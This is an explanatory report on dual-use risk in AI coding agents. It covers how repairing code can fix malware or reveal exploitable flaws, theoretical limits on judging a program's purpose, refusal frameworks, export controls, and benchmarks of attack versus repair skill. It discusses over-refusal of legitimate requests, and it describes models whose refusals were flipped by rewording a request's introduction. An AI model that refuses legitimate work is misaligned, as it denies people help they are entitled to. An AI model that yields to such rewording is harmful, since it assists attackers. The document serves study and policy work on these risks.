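# Dual-use risk in AI coding models: when the ability to fix code helps to build malware

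## How fixing code can help an attacker

A coding model is a language model that people use to write, explain or change software. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) dates the rapid improvement of such models to around 2018 and 2019, when researchers began training a new kind of neural network, the transformer, on large collections of human-written code. The early products suggested the rest of a line as a programmer typed. Later ones could take a request in plain English, or broken code and a question about what was wrong with it. A coding agent is a coding model that can read files, run programs and edit code over many steps.

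Much of what programmers want from AI coding models is help fixing code. Ji and colleagues include finding and patching security flaws among the ways these models could improve cybersecurity. They also list three dangers: models can write insecure code, attackers can manipulate the models, and insecure code can end up in the training data of later models. Working code can be dangerous too. A model that can fix a hospital's booking system can also fix a criminal's broken program, and a correct fix to a legitimate program can show an attacker where that program was weak.

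A dual-use capability can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of scanning a codebase for flaws. Defenders do this to protect their own software, but the same scan can also be the first stage of an attack.

### What a repair consists of

When a calendar program crashes every time someone books a meeting on 29 February, a user might report the crash and the report might go to a coding agent. The agent usually begins by writing a runnable test that reproduces the failure, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering* (2025) explains. In this case, the test books a meeting on 29 February and the program crashes. The agent then searches the files and reads error messages until it finds the cause, a function that gives February 28 days in every year. It changes the function and runs the new test along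 with the project's older tests, to check that the crash has gone and that nothing else has broken. If a test fails, the agent revises the change and tries again.

Real agents follow this pattern closely. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence for repair agents in general. OpenAI trained the model behind its Codex agent to keep running tests until they passed, according to its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025).

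How much of the loop an agent really needs is less obvious. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went through 7,745 public records of agents fixing bugs in open-source projects and counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. Then they took the test runs away. On 200 bugs, they told agents not to run the project's code and left out the supporting software that the code needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed 63% of the bugs under that restriction and 64% without it. Across the two commercial agents in the study the gap was 1.25 percentage points, too small to be statistically significant. These agents were finding most faults by reading. If that holds more widely, a developer who stops an agent from running code takes away little of its skill at repair. (The bugs came from ordinary projects such as the web framework Django, so the figures may not carry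 over to malicious software.)

Lin and colleagues also found that between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the tests that the agents chose to run. A passing test shows only that the program does what the test checks, not that the program should do it. No step in the loop checks what the software is for, so an agent could fix a leap-year bug in spyware exactly as it fixed the one in the calendar.

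### From bug to exploit

NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines a bug as an unexpected and relatively small defect in a system. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a program do what its owner does not want. For example, software used by many online shops might have a vulnerability that lets anyone see any past order by typing in its number. The patch, which is the change that removes the flaw, would add a check that the order belongs to the customer asking for it.

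A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real. In the shop example, a tester could open two accounts and use one to view an order placed by the other. An exploit is code that uses the vulnerability to do something unauthorised, such as a script that collects strangers' home addresses from their orders.

The same proof of concept can help someone fix a vulnerability or plan an attack on it. For the person fixing it, the proof of concept is the first step in the repair loop. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) draws on a collection that includes 106 vulnerabilities with tests of this kind. Each test fails on the vulnerable version of the code and passes on the patched one, so the researchers could use it to judge patches written by language models.

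Malware is software made to act against the interests of the people whose systems it runs on, without their consent. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that only someone with a digital key can restore them, then demands money for their return. NIST, the US standards institute, collects official definitions of malware. They include little about how the code has to work, and most depend on purpose or permission. One covers software "intentionally included or inserted in a system for a harmful purpose", and several others require an "unauthorized process".

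### When the program is malicious

Fixing code can lead to harm in two ways. In one, the program is itself malware, and the fix makes it work.

Criminals' software has bugs too, and these sometimes help their victims. In December 2020 two volunteers, Fabian Wosar and Michael Gillespie, noticed that a ransomware gang called DarkSide was reusing keys, so a key from one victim's case could unlock files in another. They kept the flaw quiet and looked for victims to help. The following month the antivirus company Bitdefender, which had found the same flaw, announced a free recovery tool. DarkSide declared the problem fixed the next day and thanked Bitdefender for its help, according to ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021). In May 2021 the gang's ransomware led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East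 Coast, and the pipeline's operator paid $4.4 million for a key.

Bitdefender had in effect told the attackers which bug to fix. Something similar happened in 2014 with ransomware called CryptoDefense, which left a copy of the decryption key on the victim's computer. Wosar quietly used the mistake to rescue at least 350 machines. Then the security company Symantec described the flaw in a blog post, and within 24 hours the attackers were spreading a corrected version, which later made $325 million under a new name.

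Bitdefender rejects the criticism. Its director of threat research, Bogdan Botezatu, told ProPublica that most victims would never hear of a secret tool, and that DarkSide might have spotted the flaw anyway. He may be right, but a bug in malware can still be very useful to the people the malware targets, and fixing the bug removes that benefit.

Both repairs predate coding agents. Human programmers made them in about a day once they knew something was wrong, so an agent would have saved DarkSide hours at most. The uplift, meaning the ability a model gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide, would probably be larger for a criminal who lacked such programmers or had not noticed the flaw. Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5, a model the company withdrew and then redeployed in 2026, accordingly permit debugging in general but forbid debugging malware.

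### When the program is honest

On the other route nothing is wrong with the program's purpose. The fix does the damage, by showing where the flaw was.

Anyone who compares the old and new versions of the shop software will find an added check on the order page and can work out what the old version lacked. Shops that have not installed the update still lack that check. Someone with a copy of another organisation's code could also ask a coding model to repair it, then read the changes as a list of weak points.

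Researchers knew about the problem long before language models could write code. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues defined it precisely in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Given a program P and its patched version P′, the task is to find an input x that is unsafe to run on P but safe to run on P′. This is the same pattern as the repair test, which fails on the old version and passes on the new one. Using patches from Windows Update, their system found such inputs for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes. They covered only flaws in which a program fails to check its input properly, and they did not claim success in every case. They also counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, which is a looser standard than gaining an unauthorised result and often closer to a proof of concept.

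*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how often coding agents could recover a vulnerability and how often they could exploit it. The agents received the old and patched versions of real programs, 100 pairs in all, in the compiled form that computers run, with no source code or description of the flaw. To recover a vulnerability, an agent had to produce an input that triggered the failure only in the old version. To exploit it, the agent had to attack a running copy of the program and retrieve a secret stored on the same machine. The best performer, Codex with GPT-5.6, recovered 88% of the vulnerabilities but exploited only 20%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 recovered 85% and exploited 6%.

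Having the patched version helped Codex write exploits. On a subset of 20 tasks, it exploited two programs (10%) without the patched version and five (25%) with it, but with so few programs the size of the effect is very uncertain. The test programs lacked some common protections. When the researchers switched these on, Codex could still exploit two of the 20 programs it had exploited before. The researchers ran the main tests with safeguards off, under trusted access, which gives verified users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. The figures therefore measure what the agents can do without safeguards, and a member of the public might get much less.

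Attackers can benefit from any of this only because there is a delay between developers publishing a fix and users installing it. *PoCEvolve* (2026) reports that developers had patched 97.1% of the vulnerabilities in its dataset before public disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days. During that gap, anyone can read the fix, but many users don't know they need it. Users are also slow to patch after disclosure. The median time that companies took to patch critical bugs rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The same article quotes a researcher at the security firm Dream whose team saw an attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. This is a single case, and it compares a fast attacker with a typical defender, but even a much slower attacker would have weeks to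 use an exploit before a typical company patched the flaw.

Holding back patches would not solve this, because the flaw would still be there. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, partly because a patch can be enough to build one. The company still endorses the security community's long-standing view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

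### One correction, two programs

A hypothetical example shows how little code may reveal about its purpose. A programmer has a function that takes a file and a key and produces an encrypted copy. It works on small files, but large files are damaged after decryption. The programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent encrypts and decrypts a large test file and finds that the result differs from the original. It traces the fault to the way the function handles large files, corrects it and repeats the test. This time the decrypted file matches the original.

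If the function belongs to a backup tool, customers can now restore their large files. If it belongs to ransomware, the attacker can now keep a promise to restore files after payment, which is what the extortion depends on. The correction is the same in both cases. The differences lie elsewhere:

| | Backup tool | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the files | The tool's user | The victim |
| Who consented to the encryption | The owner | The attacker alone |
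| Who holds the key | The owner, or someone the owner chose | The attacker |

The faulty function may contain nothing about ownership, consent or control of the key. These are part of the context, which covers everything that bears on what a task is for: the surrounding files, the conversation, the user's identity and their permission to act. An agent that can see the whole project might find a ransom note, while one that sees only the function might have just the request to judge by.

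The ransomware half of the example closely resembles a real case. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) describes ransomware that permanently destroys any file larger than 128 kilobytes, so that even the attackers cannot restore it. DarkSide's bug let some victims recover their files for free, so fixing it only hurt victims. Fixing VECT's bug, which helps nobody, would let victims who paid recover their data, but it would also give victims a reason to pay the gang.

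Even observing what a program does may not show whether it is malicious. In *CryptoLock (and Drop It)* (2016), Scaife, Carter and colleagues described a detector that looked for ransomware by monitoring changes to a user's documents. It caught all 492 ransomware samples in their test. Of 30 ordinary Windows applications, it flagged only the file archiver 7-zip, which was archiving the user's documents. Behaviour therefore distinguished ransomware from legitimate programs quite well, but failed when a legitimate program did much the same job. The researchers acknowledged that the detector could not tell whether a user or ransomware was encrypting the files, so they had it pause the program and ask the user.

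### Declining to help

The developer of a coding model often has no such person to ask. The model or its provider can refuse a request, but refusing the programmer with the backup tool would be over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request. When OpenAI released Codex in 2025, it named malware development as a risk and warned that safeguards could interfere with legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as programming the core of an operating system. Developers can also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. These measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls, including the classifier.

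## Theory: why code alone does not show what it is for

To refuse every harmful repair and accept every legitimate one, a coding model would need a way to tell them apart. The obvious way is to examine the program. Antivirus researchers faced much the same problem in the 1980s, and one of them proved that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from examining a program.

### What Cohen and Rice proved

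In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1984) considered whether any procedure could examine a program and always decide correctly whether it was a virus. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a version of itself.

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. If such a procedure, D, existed, someone could write a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to a very capable coding model as much as to a simple virus scanner.

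Viruses are one case of something more general. In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program behaves in some particular way, as long as some programs behave that way and others don't. (The theorem covers only behaviour. Checking whether a program's text contains a certain word is easy.)

David Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives an argument about viruses that also shows roughly why Rice's theorem holds. He starts with any program P and adds an instruction at the end that infects a file. Because P might itself infect files, he redirects everything it writes to temporary copies. The combined program then infects a file only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether any program finishes or runs for ever, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for all programs.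 Similar arguments work for other behaviours, harmful or not.

### Imperfect detection

These proofs rule out a detector that always answers and is always right. They don't establish how often a good detector must be wrong, which in practice could be rarely. Evans points out that a detector could avoid all false alarms by passing every program, or all misses by flagging every program. Antivirus companies settle somewhere in between. Cohen had similarly suggested in 1984 that people might accept some false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses. Scaife and colleagues built a ransomware detector that missed none of the samples in its test, which is consistent with Cohen's and Rice's proofs.

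When malicious requests are rare, even a classifier with low error rates can flag mostly legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one repair request in 10,000 involves malware, and that a classifier catches 99% of those requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones. If the provider refused everything the classifier flagged, about 99 in every 100 refused requests would be legitimate.

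Evans also describes avoiding the problem by restricting what a program can do instead of predicting what it will do. Software that monitors a running program and intervenes when it misbehaves could in theory be perfect. But Evans says it is difficult to define misbehaviour precisely enough to stop all malicious activity without also stopping useful programs.

### Consent lies outside the program

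That difficulty would remain even if Cohen and Rice had been wrong and a detector could list everything a program would ever do. Given the encryption function that the backup tool and the ransomware share, the detector would produce the same list for both, and the list would not show whether the owner had consented.

Cohen's own definition of a virus covers some legitimate programs. A compiler, for example, is a tool that turns the code people write into a program that a computer can run. When it compiles a new version of itself, it meets the definition, and Cohen called it a "legitimate virus". Anyone who wanted to detect viruses by their behaviour would first have to define legitimate use. Evans gives a more everyday example, a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker doing what the computer's owner wants, or a nuisance that the owner has knowingly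 accepted in exchange for something else.

Code often contains clues to its purpose. For example, non-standard encryption across large parts of a file system typically suggests ransomware, according to *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), a guide to refusal policy from the AI security company Irregular. But the user usually decides which files a model sees, so it may not see these clues.

### Is safety a property of the model?

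The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an answer is safe depends on the setting in which someone uses it, which an adversary can hide. They conclude that a model lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse, however well its developer trains it.

One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads its victim to a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a project deadline, and the model drafting it is not shown the malicious page behind the link. The model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a model could reliably refuse to repair the encryption function for criminals only by refusing to repair it for everyone.

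Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be placed where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also want providers to review accounts after the fact, when a reviewer can look at hundreds of requests together and may have an actual attack as evidence of what the user intended. They see some use in training models to refuse, and they make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

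Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that the original essay made important points but overgeneralised. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements against either kind are unhelpful. The objection is modest, and the exceptions in the original essay already cover part of it.

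Nobody can misuse an ability that a model lacks. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed risky material from models' training data, using safe stand-ins for information about bioweapons. The resulting models were less able to produce harmful information and did just as well on most other tasks. The protection was also harder to tamper with, even in models that anyone could download and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had used bioweapons as an example, arguing that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a terrorist. The experiment doesn't refute their argument, because it reduced the risk without eliminating it, but it suggests that a developer can make a model safer without knowing anything about its users.

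This seems unlikely to work for code repair. A developer could perhaps remove malware samples from the training data, but filtering out the ability to repair code would leave a coding model that cannot fix code. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to be mostly right about repair.

The argument is weaker for coding agents than for a model that drafts a single email, because an agent may be able to read the whole project, including any ransom note. An attacker can hide the incriminating files, but the agent will then probably miss faults that start in those files.

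### What an agent cannot check

Even an agent that can read every file has to take the user's word for some of the most important facts. A user who asks for help testing a company's server may own the server, work for its owner or have broken into it. *Navigating Dual-Use* notes that someone can easily change the stated purpose of a request, for example by claiming to be testing their own system.

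*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) identifies the same weakness in safety systems that try to account for context. They typically infer the context from the request itself, so an adversary can make it up. The paper proposes using evidence from outside the conversation that is harder to fake, such as a confirmed institutional affiliation or identity checks like those banks run on new customers.

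Looking at one request at a time creates a further problem. A harmful project can consist entirely of requests that each look harmless.

### Judging the content of a request

If stated intentions are unreliable, a provider could ignore them. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, propose that providers instead judge a request by what it would accomplish technically.

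Part of their case is that current models are inconsistent. They gave three leading models two versions of a request to collect files of stored credentials from a company's cloud storage and erase the logs. The requested actions were identical and only the introduction differed, yet all three models refused one version and complied with the other. (Wording can also hurt honest users, since security vocabulary may prompt a refusal.)

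To build the framework, security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them while ignoring any stated intent. Then they looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and added or redefined dimensions until they could find no more obvious pairs. They ended up with five dimensions:

- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack's work that the model would do. Scanning code for common vulnerabilities makes a minimal contribution, and also writing exploits for them makes a meaningful one. Finding targets and running the exploits as well would amount to nearly full automation.
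- **Offensive risk** is the harm to expect if the user means harm. It covers how likely and how severe the damage is, how far it could spread, and whether anyone could detect or reverse it.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of security expertise in the answer, from that of a non-expert to that of someone with ten or more years' experience. The user's own expertise doesn't count.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation.
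- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest users would make a similar request.

The dimensions combine into two estimates, an answer's danger and its defensive value. Danger depends on how much the answer raises the chance of a successful attack and how much harm the attack would do. Linder and colleagues judge the first factor from contribution and complexity. Defensive value depends mainly on benefit and frequency, but complexity also counts, because an expert-level answer can help an inexperienced defender as well as an inexperienced attacker. Each provider decides how much danger to accept for a given defensive value.

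Asking how to make software start automatically on a Windows computer is nearly identical to asking how to do it on a Cisco network device, and established catalogues of attack techniques put both requests in the same category. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as low risk and quite common among legitimate users. They rate the Cisco request as medium risk, quite uncommon and much more technically demanding, partly because such devices are less able to detect an intruder. Given these ratings, a provider could reasonably answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

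### Applying the framework to a crash

Linder and colleagues do not rate a request to fix a crash, but their categories can be applied to one. Suppose an encryption function crashes whenever it meets an empty file. In one version of the request, the agent sees only the function. In the other, it sees the whole project, including a ransom note. Plausible ratings would be:

| Dimension | Function alone | Project with ransom note |
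|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | Low or high, depending on which uses count | High |
| Technical complexity | Non-expert | Non-expert |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Extremely common | Extremely rare |

The framework handles the ransom note well. The contents of the files sharply change both risk and frequency, so a user would gain nothing by claiming to be running a harmless test.

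The function alone is harder to judge. When a request could serve several possible attacks, Linder and colleagues suggest either averaging the danger across them or taking the worst case. A crash fix for an encryption function is nearly harmless on average, because few people who ask for one are writing ransomware, but in the worst case it helps an extortionist. A provider's choice between the two methods could therefore decide the answer before anyone looks at the code.

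The defensive-benefit dimension also fits repair badly. The strictest of the paper's example policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Most bug fixes have nothing to do with security, so a provider that applied this policy to every request would refuse to fix the leap-year bug in the calendar. The policy is presumably meant only for security requests, but then someone has to decide which repairs count. Linder and colleagues offer the policy as an illustration and say it is certain to be too restrictive.

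Contribution can also understate the danger because it measures the model's share of the work. Correcting one line of a large program is a tiny share, even if the program was useless without the correction. DarkSide's fix, however little code it took, mattered because later victims could no longer recover their files for free. Measuring how much better the malware works after the repair would probably capture the danger more accurately than measuring how much of the code the model wrote.

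### What the framework still misses

The framework rates each request separately, so it can miss an attack spread over many requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this, citing an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, and call their approach necessary but not sufficient. They want providers to add checks that look across a user's requests.

Experts assigned the paper's ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much expertise a particular data-extraction task needs. They judged frequency largely from their own professional experience, and the paper recommends using real data instead. The paper illustrates its policies with sample requests but gives no error rates for them on real traffic, so it is unclear how much better the policies would do than current models.

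The ratings also don't distinguish advice from action. A model that explains a fix and an agent that installs it on a live system could receive the same scores, although a provider might want to allow only the explanation. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction later.

Ignoring stated intent altogether may go too far. A user who announces a plan to rob a company has given real evidence of intent, because hardly anyone has a reason to invent a bad purpose, whereas an attacker has every reason to invent a good one. It is sensible for a model to refuse such a user. The three inconsistent models are still a problem because an attacker could leave the announcement out.

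None of this shows whether the user has permission. If a company's administrator and an intruder using the administrator's password send the same request, the framework gives both the same ratings, as its designers intended. To address this, they suggest trusted access, with stricter checks for users who want more access.

### The Wassenaar controls

Governments have also tried to define dangerous software by what it does. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on a list of military and dual-use goods that should need an export licence. It had 41 members in 2018 (Garrett Hinck, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*), and each applies the list through its own laws. After the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents, Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the list in 2013.

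To meet the definition, software had to be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. It also had to extract data, or change a program's normal execution so that the program would run instructions from outside. The definition did not mention the consent of the computer's owner.

The controls covered the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. One reason, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists*, was that anyone taking an infected laptop abroad might otherwise have broken the law. The negotiators also excluded debuggers, which programmers use to find faults in running code.

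Security companies objected that the definition still described many of their own products. Some protective software hooks into a system and modifies its code. The control on development technology could also have covered proofs of concept, which researchers send one another to get vulnerabilities fixed. Katie Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the controls for the United States, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026) that the wording inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, threatening "catastrophic delays for defenders".

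When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, according to its account in the Federal Register (2021). Many commenters warned that the rule could cripple legitimate research. The department dropped the proposal, and the United States returned to talks with the other members. The talks failed in 2016, but the members reached an agreement in December 2017.

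The members kept the 2013 definition and added exemptions. The control on technology no longer applied when people exchanged it as part of vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Both exemptions depend on who is involved. Vulnerability disclosure, for instance, means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Another exemption covered software that delivers updates authorised by a system's owner or operator. Hinck thought the changes addressed some of the researchers' concerns, but he was unsure how they would help legitimate security tools used for other purposes.

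The United States adopted the revised controls in an interim rule that took effect in March 2022. This time regulators received only 12 comments, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). The exemptions may explain much of the drop, though some critics may have tired of the subject after six years.

The American rule also lets companies export many of these products without a licence, but withdraws that permission if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product against a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". The regulators made the permission depend on what the exporter knows about the customer because inspecting the product could not show whether someone would use it that way.

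## Capability tests: do repair skill and attack skill rise together?

If a coding model often cannot tell what a repair is for, a developer might hope to build one that is good at fixing software but bad at attacking it. Such a model could still fix a bug in ransomware, but it would struggle to turn a published patch into an exploit. Whether a developer can build one depends on how closely the two skills are linked. Researchers can study the link with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. The most useful benchmarks for this purpose test a model separately on attacking and fixing the same flaws.

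### Attack and repair on the same flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Agents received the same crash report whether they were attacking or repairing. An attack passed if it reproduced the visible signs of the flaw, and a repair passed if the patched program could be built and no longer showed them.

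| Model and harness | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.5 did best at both attack and repair. Opus 4.7 was slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex at attack but much worse at repair. On one type of flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, Opus 4.7 succeeded at all 20 attacks but only 11 repairs.

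The two OpenAI models are easier to compare because they ran in the same harness. GPT-5.5 managed 40 more attacks than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs, so nearly all the improvement on these flaws was in attack. However, the attacks were closer to proofs of concept than to exploits.

Models may have seen public flaws and their fixes during training, so Heldt and colleagues also tested seven agents in five software environments for which nobody had published the relevant flaw or its fix. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Attack scores were higher in three environments and repair scores in two. An agent's attack score was a poor guide to its repair score. Qwen3.8 Max scored 0.53 for attack and zero for repair, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 for attack and 0.32 for repair. But the researchers marked attack and repair by different criteria, chose software they knew well,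 and had at most ten comparisons per agent. The results are too limited to establish that the skills are unrelated, but they make it hard to argue that the two are a single skill.

### From one generation to the next

Comparing rival models does not show how these skills change when a developer improves its own models. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models from three developers on real flaws in open-source projects. In one version of the task, the agent received a proof of concept and a crash report and had to write a patch. In the other, it received only the project and had to find a flaw, trigger it and then fix it. The table gives each agent's success rate.

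| Older and newer model | Patching a known flaw | Finding and triggering a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, then 4.6 | 82.3, then 84.1 | 24.9, then 39.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, then GPT-5.4 | 58.5, then 87.1 | 30.2, then 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro | 77.6, then 83.0 | 29.6, then 47.4 |

Both scores rose for all three developers, and the developer with the largest gain in patching also had the largest gain in finding flaws. The comparison is rough because the older models were tested on 615 tasks and the newer ones on an expanded set of 920. A spending limit of $10 per task also held back the Claude models, which cost more to run.

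The right-hand column measures only the part of an attack that also serves defenders, which is finding a flaw. Once the newer models had found and triggered a flaw, they fixed it without breaking the project's tests in 92% to 97% of cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that finding flaws is the main bottleneck. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that *EVMbench*, a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), led its designers to the same conclusion.

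Some of the apparent progress in repair may be progress at passing patching benchmarks. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models have improved much faster at removing the symptoms of a flaw than at writing patches that pass tests of the behavior the developers intended. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches added a check where the program crashed but left the underlying defect in place.

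### What the 2025 tests add

The best evidence that repair skill can improve without attack skill also improving comes from an older benchmark, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). It scored eight agents on detecting, exploiting and patching 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. The agents had three attempts at each task.

Two of the agents used OpenAI's o3 model. In a simple harness that let it type commands, o3 patched 35% of the flaws and exploited 37.5%. In OpenAI's Codex harness, which has tools for reading and editing files, it patched 90% and exploited 47.5%. Better tools more than doubled its repair score but added only ten points to its attack score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a similar pattern, patching 60% in the simple harness and 87.5% in Claude Code, while its exploit rate fell from 67.5% to 57.5%. However, only the simple harness used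 the model's extended-thinking version.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that editing tools help with patches and may do little for exploits. Refusals are another possible reason for the gap, since the o3 agent in Codex refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, while the one in the simple harness almost never did. Refusals could have lowered the Codex agent's exploit score but not raised its patching score. So a developer can apparently make an agent much better at repair by giving it better tools, at least when the model is already capable of more than its harness allows.

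The other tests from this period have less to say about the balance:

- *SEC-bench* (2025) drew on 200 real flaws. The best agents produced working proofs of concept for 18% and patches for 34%. Scores this low mostly show how quickly the field has moved since.
- *SECODEPLT* (2024) covers 44 types of flaw in Python, C, C++ and Java. It scores models on writing secure code, detecting flaws and patching them, and finds them limited at the last two. Attack appears only in a separate simulation, in which models could produce complete attacks on a small network, so the benchmark does not compare attack and repair on the same flaws.

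DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a larger contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. In its 2025 final, teams' systems had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that experts had planted the flaws and that teams could not touch their systems once the round began. In total, 77% of the planted flaws were found and 61% were patched, across 54 million lines of code. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) credits these figures to a single system, but they appear to be combined totals for all the finalists.

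The contest scored discovery and patching but not exploitation. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), an account by one of the competing teams, DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, included all three but used simplified programs built for the purpose. The 2025 results are good evidence that automated repair works on real software, but they don't directly measure what the same systems could have done for an attacker.

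### Why the skills overlap

One of the BountyBench flaws shows how much work an attacker and a repairer have in common. Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete other organisations' projects because the code never checked whether they had permission.

Someone who wants to fix this first has to understand how Lunary's code handles users, organisations and projects. Next they have to locate the fault, a missing check in the deletion code. Then they need an input that triggers it, in this case a request from one test user to delete another's project. Finally they have to see whether the project has gone.

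Attackers and repairers both need all four steps. The repairer then adds the missing check and repeats the last two steps to see whether the deletion now fails. In the successful patch that Zhang and colleagues describe, the check was a single added condition, and almost all the difficulty lay in the four steps that an attacker also needs.

Some repair systems use attacks to test their patches. *P2Patch* (2026) describes one that blocks a known attack on a flaw and then attacks the patched program, looking for other ways to reach the same flaw. If it finds one, it revises the patch. Removing this system's ability to attack would make its repairs worse.

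Locating the fault is often the hardest of the four steps, and it is the step a published patch helps an attacker with most. Brumley and colleagues had automated part of the process of turning patches into exploits by 2008. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. With three attempts per patch, Claude Opus 4.5 produced proofs of concept for two of the flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Claude Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview turned eight of these into working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix for that flaw 18 days before it released the corrected browser.

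The models also did well without source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. The exploits cost about $2,000 each on average. No other model built any. The developer ran these tests on its own models with safeguards off, and the Firefox exploits were tested against only the browser's code engine, not the whole browser.

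### Where the skills part

Opus 4.8 produced proofs of concept for 15 of the 21 Windows flaws but no complete exploits. Modern systems have protections that make it hard to turn a crash into control, and defeating them takes skills that a repairer rarely needs, because someone fixing a flaw can stop once they understand the crash. Wijayadi and colleagues found a similar drop between recovering flaws and exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks, more than its ability to find complex flaws.

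Reliability matters more for attack than for repair. A repair agent can fail ten times on its own copy of a program and lose only time, whereas a failed attack may crash a live target and alert its owner. When Xiao and colleagues gave models 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept on every attempt for seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so for only one. A benchmark that counts the best of three attempts hides this difference in consistency.

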